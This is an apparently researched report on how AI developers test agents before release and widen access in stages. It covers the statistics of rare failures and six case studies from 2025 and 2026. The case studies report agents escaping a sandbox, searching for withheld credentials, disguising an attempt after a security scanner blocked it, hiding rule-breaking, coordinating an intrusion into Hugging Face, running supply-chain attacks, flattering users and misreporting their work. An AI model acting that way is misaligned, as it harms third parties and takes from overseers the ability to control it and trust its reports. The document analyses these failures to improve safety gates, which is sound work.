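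Heron never took the forbidden shortcut in 500 honeypot tests, which puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate at which it would. If the developer discards the 140 runs in which Heron remarked that the situation looked staged, the bound rises to 0.8%.

Developers are far from being able to run enough trials of this kind to show that a model meets a limit on catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million for the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A model that does 10 million tasks a day completes about 3.65 billion a year. If any one of those tasks could cause such an event, the developer would need more than 100 quadrillion runs without a failure to show that the model meets the limit.

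### What can break the rule

The rule depends on the runs being independent, the test tasks resembling real ones, the grader catching every failure, and the developer releasing the same model it tested.

Test runs aren't independent when their scenarios are too similar. Suppose Heron's 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 100 small variations of each. If Heron reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Usually the results overlap only partially. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 920 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.33%. A new scenario therefore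 adds more evidence than another variation of an old one.

A clean record also provides no evidence about kinds of tasks that the test left out. If 1% of real tasks involve expired passwords and none of the test tasks did, Heron could fail all of those real tasks, or 100,000 in every 10 million. Similarly, a model that recognises the test could pass it and still fail in real use, however realistic the test tasks are.

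Williams and colleagues measured one form of this problem in their replay forecasts for GPT-5.4. They estimated that with a perfect simulation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for ordinary chat, but they studied single replies and misbehaviour common enough to count, so the result may not hold for rare failures in long tasks.

Graders can miss failures. If a grader catches a share s of them, n runs with no flags support an upper bound of 3/(s × n) on the failure rate, so a grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound. Graders also raise false alarms. If one flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, a test of 3 million runs produces about 3,000 flags. Staff would have to check them all, because a single real failure would undermine the claim.

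Finally, the bound applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer that finds a failure will normally retrain the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in conventional software. A repair may introduce a worse fault, and testers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the program for a long time without failure. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Developers have less reason to assume that earlier good results still hold after retraining, because it can alter weights throughout a model, whereas programmers can at least see which lines they changed.

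### The limits of testing in aircraft, cars and reactors

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

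Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't close the gap. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as six bugs were removed. If it kept improving at the same pace, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

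They also calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). On that basis, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), conclude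 that verifying some claims about deaths and injuries would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence.

One solution is to rely less on any single component. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater safety must get it from separate protections.

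A developer could treat Heron and its monitor in the same way. Showing that Heron attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs with no attempts. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts takes about 300 staged attempts, all of them caught. If the two fail independently, a forbidden action gets through in fewer than one in a million tasks. Testing them separately takes about 1% of the runs that a direct test would need.

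The assumption of independence is the weak point here as well. Engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that one would be right when another was wrong. Littlewood and Strigini report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. A monitor built on a model similar to Heron could likewise struggle with the cases where Heron goes wrong. The staged attempts would also have to resemble Heron's real failures, which the developer may never have seen.

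### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The rule of three does not account for what the developer knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates that belief with the test results.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that Heron never edits forbidden files and a 10% chance that it does so once in 10,000 tasks on average. If Heron had this fault, 30,000 runs would all be clean only 5% of the time, so a clean result cuts the probability of the fault from 10% to about 0.55%. If the suspected fault appears only once in a million tasks, the same clean result cuts its probability from 10% to just 9.7%. Nearly all the assurance about very rare faults therefore comes from the developer's starting belief, which has to be justified with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example in which testers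 can run a system for only 1,000 hours but want to claim that it typically runs for a million without failing. They essentially have to believe the claim before they start testing.

A developer's record with earlier models supports only a weak prior if that record is short. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight models that all met the bar, the ninth would have a 90% chance of meeting it. Even that figure assumes the ninth is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

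It is debatable whether successive AI models are similar enough for the record of earlier models to count as evidence about a new one. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which supports using the record. But calculator hacking, in which the model pretended to search the web, was new in GPT-5.1, and testers could not have foreseen it from the previous model's record. A more capable model can also do things that earlier ones could not attempt. And if developers tested all their models in similar ways, every test could have missed the same problem. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to common behaviour in closely related versions, but it gives much less support to a claim that a new model will never commit serious sabotage.

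### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A pass-or-fail result leaves out how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information to estimate risks in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
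2. For each query, estimate the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, called the elicitation probability. Researchers can sample many responses, or read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
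4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns, even when the rest of the data do not.

For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a 10⁻³ chance of producing a harmful answer and the tenth-worst has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenth-worst of 1,000 is about as bad as the worst we would expect among 100, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a 10^−1.69 chance of a harmful answer, or about 2%. A test that sampled one answer to each of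 the original 1,000 queries would probably have found no failures.

Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and it happened 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

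An error of a factor of ten is large for a release decision. Even with samples of 1,000 queries, the average error was larger still, at a factor of about 16 to 29, depending on the size of the simulated deployment. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning that a risk will grow with use, but it would be a poor reason to pass a model that is just under a limit.

The evidence on alignment is thinner. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, each assigning it a job and a personality. The model then chose between two actions in situations that tested whether it would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The cases that matter most are those in which no instructions in the sample pushed the probability of the bad choice above 50%. In those cases, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18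 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from how it acts as an agent.

The method has other limits. Because it uses only the ten highest scores, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the sample and didn't study what happens when users' queries change. The forecast also depends on near-misses. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a specific trigger, such as a particular date, and otherwise has no tendency to do so, the ten worst queries in an ordinary sample won't reveal the problem.

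*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure rare behaviour with fewer runs. The method, importance sampling, uses an altered, less safe version of the model to produce harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from that model as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is 10% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably have contained no harmful ones. But this estimate is for a particular query, so the developer still has to know how often users will send queries like it.

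Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages instead. They find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, find the worst tenth of those, and so on. Four stages reach a one-in-10,000 event, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The search works because length is a matter of degree, so it can move gradually towards the worst prompts. It can't do this when an agent either deletes a database or leaves it alone, unless testers can score how close the agent came to deleting it. Eshra and colleagues also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and warn against reading the results as "estimates of deployment prevalence".

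*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its highest risk scores more accurately. The fine-tuning uses a training signal only when it would also lower the risk score for that task. If this works for serious misconduct, a developer could forecast from a small test with more confidence, but would first have to check that the training had reduced the misconduct and not just the score used to measure it.

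### From trials to calendar time

The number of runs a developer needs depends on the claim it is testing. Buying more computers lets it do more runs at once but doesn't make each run shorter, so the test takes at least as long as a single run. The table assumes that the developer can run 10,000 copies of the agent at the same time.

| Length of one run | Claim about failures per run | Clean runs needed | Shortest time for one round |
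|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Under 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 hours |
| 1 day | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 week | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| 1 week | Under 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 weeks, or nearly 6 years |

For short tasks, a developer with enough computing power can support quite strong claims in a day or two, though reviewing the results takes longer. If a test of 3 million runs produces 3,000 false alarms and staff spend ten minutes on each, the review takes 500 hours. For week-long tasks, 3,000 clean runs show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. That round would still take a week if the developer ran 30,000 copies of the model instead of 10,000.

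Each repair adds another round, because the clean runs have to come from the repaired model. Three full rounds of week-long runs, with a five-day repair after each of the first two, take at least 31 days. The developer could start a repair sooner by stopping the round at the first failure, but it might then not discover faults that appear late in the week until the next round.

Repeated rounds also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose Heron fails in 1 of every 1,000 week-long runs and the repairs change nothing. Each round of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the chance of at least one such round in three is about 14%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the developer would need about 4,100 runs in each round. The developer should therefore decide before testing how many rounds it will allow, and report the failed rounds along with the one that passed.

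If the risk stayed the same from hour to hour, 168 separate one-hour runs would be as informative as one week-long run. But an agent accumulates notes, permissions and unfinished work, so its behaviour on the sixth day may differ from its behaviour on the first. Butler and Finelli point out that when the failure rate changes over time, testers have to put the system into the states it could be in at each stage and test it there. Heron's testers could save the files and history from earlier week-long sessions and start new runs at day six. This saves time, but if an older model did the first five days of work, Heron might never have reached the same state itself. The developer still needs some complete week-long runs to check whether the shorter ones give similar results.

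## What have the gates caught, and what have they missed?

Six cases from 2025 and 2026, five involving OpenAI and one involving Anthropic, show how gates have worked in practice. For each, we ask what the developer tested, what its decision-makers knew, what emerged later, and what the developer then changed.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release. Staff ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, experts spent time talking to it, and a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress.

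The automated results for OpenAI's GPT-4o update were good, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

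The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked helpful alone but may have caused the problem together. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The user trial had the same weakness because it also measured what people liked, so a larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

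Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also decided that bad behaviour could block a launch, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the user trial looked good.

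### Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time it kept the first usable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours and restricted it to a small test group. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, which Anthropic describes in its system card. They included:

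- a large automated audit, and a second version of it with the model's awareness of tests suppressed
- tests of how well the model could evade safeguards, and checks for deliberate underperformance
- measurements of how much the model could work out without writing down any reasoning
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's own coding agents
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training
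- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most sensitive cryptographic keys

The team combined its findings into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block.

Much of the evidence was reassuring. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up, or handed in proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic had also seen it cheat during training, but couldn't tell whether similar behaviour would appear in real work.

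The behaviour did appear after the block was lifted, in the few dozen significant incidents that staff observed. Early versions searched for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them, and in several cases found some. In rare cases they tried to conceal that they had broken a rule. Automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single outputs from the model), and clearly dishonest acts in fewer than 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, a test would need at least 1.5 million completions to have a 95% chance of including one such dishonest act.

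Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour. The model that conducts its audits has trouble simulating very long sessions. A small test group can't reproduce the variety of work done across the company. The deadline also encouraged people to look for blatant failures. More time would have helped with the last problem, but not much with the first two. Small trials with outside partners also produced no reports of serious incidents, so a pilot without such reports would have been poor evidence.

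The reviewers were probably right that the model had no hidden goals, but they didn't adequately test whether an agent without such goals would do damage while trying to finish a task.

Besides changing the model's training, Anthropic plans to repeat the review for later models, rehearse it on an earlier snapshot, and run more tests inside the tools its staff use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judges that these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

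### OpenAI's long-running model, 2026

OpenAI had a similar surprise with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model went through OpenAI's existing tests, and a limited number of staff then used it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the tests failed to capture that the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

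In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back more sensitive information either.

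In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and stated this in its reasoning and comments to the user. OpenAI's controls examined one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. The model had been worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to retain them. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

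Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model could reach on that machine. It did little harm partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran. The replay also tested the monitor on the kinds of failure OpenAI had built it to catch, so the several weeks of use that followed are stronger evidence. OpenAI says it observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that period.

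### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, according to its later technical report, it found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before this finding.

The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking benchmark. OpenAI was collecting evidence of capability and had not decided on any release, so no release gate applied. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. According to the summary of the investigation in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the agents had an impossible task and were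 looking for a way out.

The general danger was already known by then. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's incidents in April, and OpenAI had paused its own long-running model. On 21 July, UK AISI published more evidence from its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an action that was prohibited or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

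More intrusions became known over the following weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Australia's public health insurance system, a service that distributes Ruby software, and a German coding forum.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, its customers were using its models with better protection than its own evaluators had. Safeguards that block attacks also hide how well a model can attack, so there is a reason to test without them. But such a test needs strong containment, which someone has to approve before the test begins.

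Afterwards, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. It also added a gate much earlier in the process. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, staff could not widely use Astra models as coding agents until the models had passed alignment tests and completed a period of restricted use. OpenAI suspended any work that used the models without meeting the new rules.

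Government testers can lose control of agents too, so an outside evaluation before release can create some of the risk it is meant to measure. UK AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an exercise of 122 runs with seven models. It had tightened its test security by 1 October, and later that month it published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

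Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after the guardrails on American frontier models interfered with the work.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI based its ExploitGym honeypot test for GPT-6 Astra on the Hugging Face incident. Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in the test. OpenAI put Sol's attack rate at 56%, while noze cites a results table that gives 48.2%. The reason for the difference is unclear.

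Astra also did better than Sol in a replay of past internal coding tasks. OpenAI said that serious flags had halved, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, across 54,218 tasks. If the tasks were independent, chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. But monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

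OpenAI also had reasons for doubt. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, Apollo Research had declined to treat its own results as substantial evidence, and UK AISI had seen Astra attack out-of-scope simulated targets when the rules on internet access were ambiguous. Transformer also raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well because it recognised the tests. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began the release on 3 September.

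On 28 September, UK AISI published a new evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, which can spread the damage to all of them. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, so the two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

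| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Attacking infrastructure around the assigned task | A supply-chain attack on targets outside the task |
| What testers counted | Attempts | Completed attacks |
| Safeguards | Recorded events but did not intervene | OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

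Part of the difference may come from ability rather than willingness, because the testers counted completed attacks and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Suppose both models had tried to attack in 40% of UK AISI's runs. If Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would be close to the published ones, even though the two were equally willing. This would do little to reassure someone deciding on a release, because the damage depends on completed attacks.

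Skill can't explain why Astra made no attempts at all in OpenAI's test, though. Training may have contributed, since OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident and paid particular attention to whether Astra respected restrictions and stayed within its authority. Astra may have learned to leave alone the infrastructure around a test but not other people's software. The wording of the rules probably matters too, since a clearer instruction about internet access almost eliminated the attacks in UK AISI's earlier test.

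UK AISI's 29.2% matters more for a gate than OpenAI's zero. It refutes the general claim that Astra stays within its authority, since one realistic setting where the claim is wrong is enough to refute it. OpenAI's zero still supports a narrower claim about one kind of temptation. Neither number estimates how often customers will see such attacks, because both teams tested Astra without its full safeguards.

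OpenAI qualified its evidence soon after the launch. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests. On 29 September, the day after UK AISI's post, it extended the card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

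Also on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal tests found more deception than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user.

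Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. But it had become better at finishing its tasks, so a developer that measured only completed tasks would have seen it as an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

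The decision-makers seem to have had fairly direct evidence of misconduct. They released the GPT-4o update when the numbers were favourable and a few testers were uneasy. Seventeen months later, they dropped a planned launch after internal tests showed a decline. This kept OpenAI's 2025 promise that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. But Rai quotes Jain as saying only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the news reports give no failure rates.

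Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. If OpenAI built that model on the same base and retrained it until it passed, the model may behave better, or it may only be better at recognising tests, since it shows more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

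### What can six published cases show?

One failure is enough to prove that a model can pass its tests and still misbehave seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their tests poorly imitated long sessions in which an agent has real tools and meets real obstacles, which helps explain why this happens. The two companies reached that diagnosis separately, with different models and tests, so the weakness is probably general.

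We can't calculate the gates' error rate from these cases, because nobody publishes the total number of release decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model all had serious faults when they reached users or staff. Those three misses would be 10% of the decisions if developers made 30 over the same period, but 1% if they made 300. Nobody publishes how many sound models passed either, and they would be hard to count, since a model may seem sound only because no one has yet found its fault.

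The cases are also a selected sample. The Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim disclosed it. Developers chose to describe several of the others, and they may be more willing to publish faults they have fixed. Ordinary successes, such as a bad checkpoint that engineers discard during training, are rarely reported. Their absence makes gates look worse than they are, while undiscovered faults make them look better. OpenAI's five cases don't show that its gates are weaker than those of companies that publish less.

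Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. The GPT-4o testers were right to feel uneasy, but we don't know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose 3 of 60 updates are bad, and testers object to 20 of the 60, including all 3 bad ones. A rule that blocks every update the testers object to would hold back 17 sound updates to stop 3 bad ones. That may be worthwhile if each delay lasts a few days, but it would be a serious drawback if each lasted months.

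GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the six that a gate clearly stopped before wider access. The case shows that a gate can hold back a model even when the developer has planned a launch and the delay would hurt its product. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it made the decision. It had just disclosed more intrusions by its agents, and Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI might have decided differently without that pressure.

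The decision also can't show how often gates hold back models that would have behaved acceptably. Outside testers could study GPT-6.1 Astra in a sandbox and compare it with the models OpenAI did release. That would give some idea of whether the release standard was set at the right level, but not of what millions of users would have experienced.

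## How should access be widened in stages, and which findings should stop it?

In staged deployment, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as evidence builds, which limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes one possible order. Access goes first to a few outside users or research partners under strict monitoring, then to verified business customers, academics with suitable credentials, and finally the public.

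Each stage also sets what the model itself can do. The guide lists limits on network and file access, human approval before the model runs code, and a cap on how long it can work alone. The table shows how the developer of Heron, the invented coding agent, might combine these limits.

| Stage | Users | Tools and permissions | Monitoring | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 30 test staff | A sandbox with copied code and no internet | Staff review every session | Heron passes its honeypots, replay and red-teaming |
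| Internal pilot | 300 engineers | Company code, but no passwords or live systems | A live monitor can pause any session, and staff read every alert | Four weeks without a serious failure |
| Outside pilot | 1,000 testers at customer companies | Customers' code and a list of approved websites | The same monitor, plus a channel for testers' reports | 14 days without a serious failure, then a week for late reports |
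| Limited release | 20,000 users | No change | Staff read serious alerts and a sample of the rest | As in the outside pilot |
| Wider tools | The same 20,000 users | Open internet access | Staff read every alert about internet use | As in the outside pilot |
| General release | All paying customers | No change | As in the limited release, with the previous model ready to take over | Access continues only while Heron stays within its limits |

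Once Heron has been released outside the company, its developer adds users or tools, but never both at once, so that staff can tell which change caused any rise in failures. A clean record also doesn't cover tools that Heron didn't have at the time. If Heron could reach only approved websites, months without a data leak are weak evidence of how safely it would use the open internet. The "wider tools" stage is the first real test of that.

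### Restrictions against misuse and against misalignment

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that continued a piece of text, in stages as early as 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. It did this to limit misuse, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI had little reason to worry about what GPT-2 might do on its own, since the model only produced text.

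Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to guard against both misalignment and misuse. It held the model back from staff for 24 hours to check for misalignment. It limited outside access to selected partners, for defensive work only, mainly to prevent misuse, since attackers could also have used the model's skill at finding software flaws.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers have focused too much on misuse of Mythos Preview. They also ask what such a model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. They cite tests by UK AISI in which Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging work on its own. When testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, though, it continued twice as often as earlier models and usually hid what it was doing. Choosing trustworthy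 partners does little to prevent this, because the danger comes from the model.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treated misuse and misalignment separately. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter refusals for accounts it considered high-risk and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get these features later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To protect against misalignment, OpenAI relied on the alignment tests before internal use and on live monitoring.

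Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that such limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

Programmes for trusted users can also make misalignment more dangerous. A trusted defender may get a version with fewer refusals and stronger tools, and these changes can let an agent that exceeds its authority do more damage. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when users handle classified information, which could leave the most capable version with the least supervision. The developer could let the customer run the monitor, so that the data stays private and someone still watches the model.

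### How much does a clean stage show?

Suppose Heron's 1,000 outside testers each give it 20 tasks a day for 14 days, or 280,000 tasks in total, and nobody detects a serious failure. By the rule of three, the rate of serious failures is below about one in 93,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. If monitoring catches only half of all serious failures, the bound rises to about one in 47,000.

These figures hold only if the tasks are independent, but one person's tasks tend to be alike. Even a correlation of 0.01 among each tester's 280 tasks would loosen the first bound from one in 93,000 to about one in 25,000. The developer would learn more from the same number of tasks if it recruited more testers and gave each fewer tasks.

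Failures discovered late have a similar effect. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion a week after it occurred, according to Fortune (2026). If Heron's failures also take a week to surface, on day 14 the developer knows the outcome of only the first 140,000 tasks. Even with a monitor that eventually catches every failure, the bound on that day is one in 47,000. Heron's developer therefore waits another week before widening access.

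Astra's first stage was shorter than this. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". A model can perform a very large number of tasks in a few days, but customers have little time to discover harm.

The same arithmetic can help a developer decide how quickly to expand. If a monitor catches a share s of failures and has detected none in n tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/(s × n). A next stage with g times as many tasks could then contain up to 3g/s failures on average. The size of the earlier stage cancels out, so this limit depends only on how many times larger the next stage is and what share of failures the monitor catches.

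Heron's limited release has 20 times as many users as the outside pilot. With a monitor that catches half of all failures, the developer should prepare for up to 120 serious failures in two weeks. If the developer could cope with only 30, it should expand access fivefold instead, or improve the monitor first.

### What real use can and cannot teach

In what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model to a limited group, studies what goes wrong, fixes it, and then widens access. OpenAI argues that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers need limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. For example, limited internal use of its long-running model revealed a persistence that existing tests had missed.

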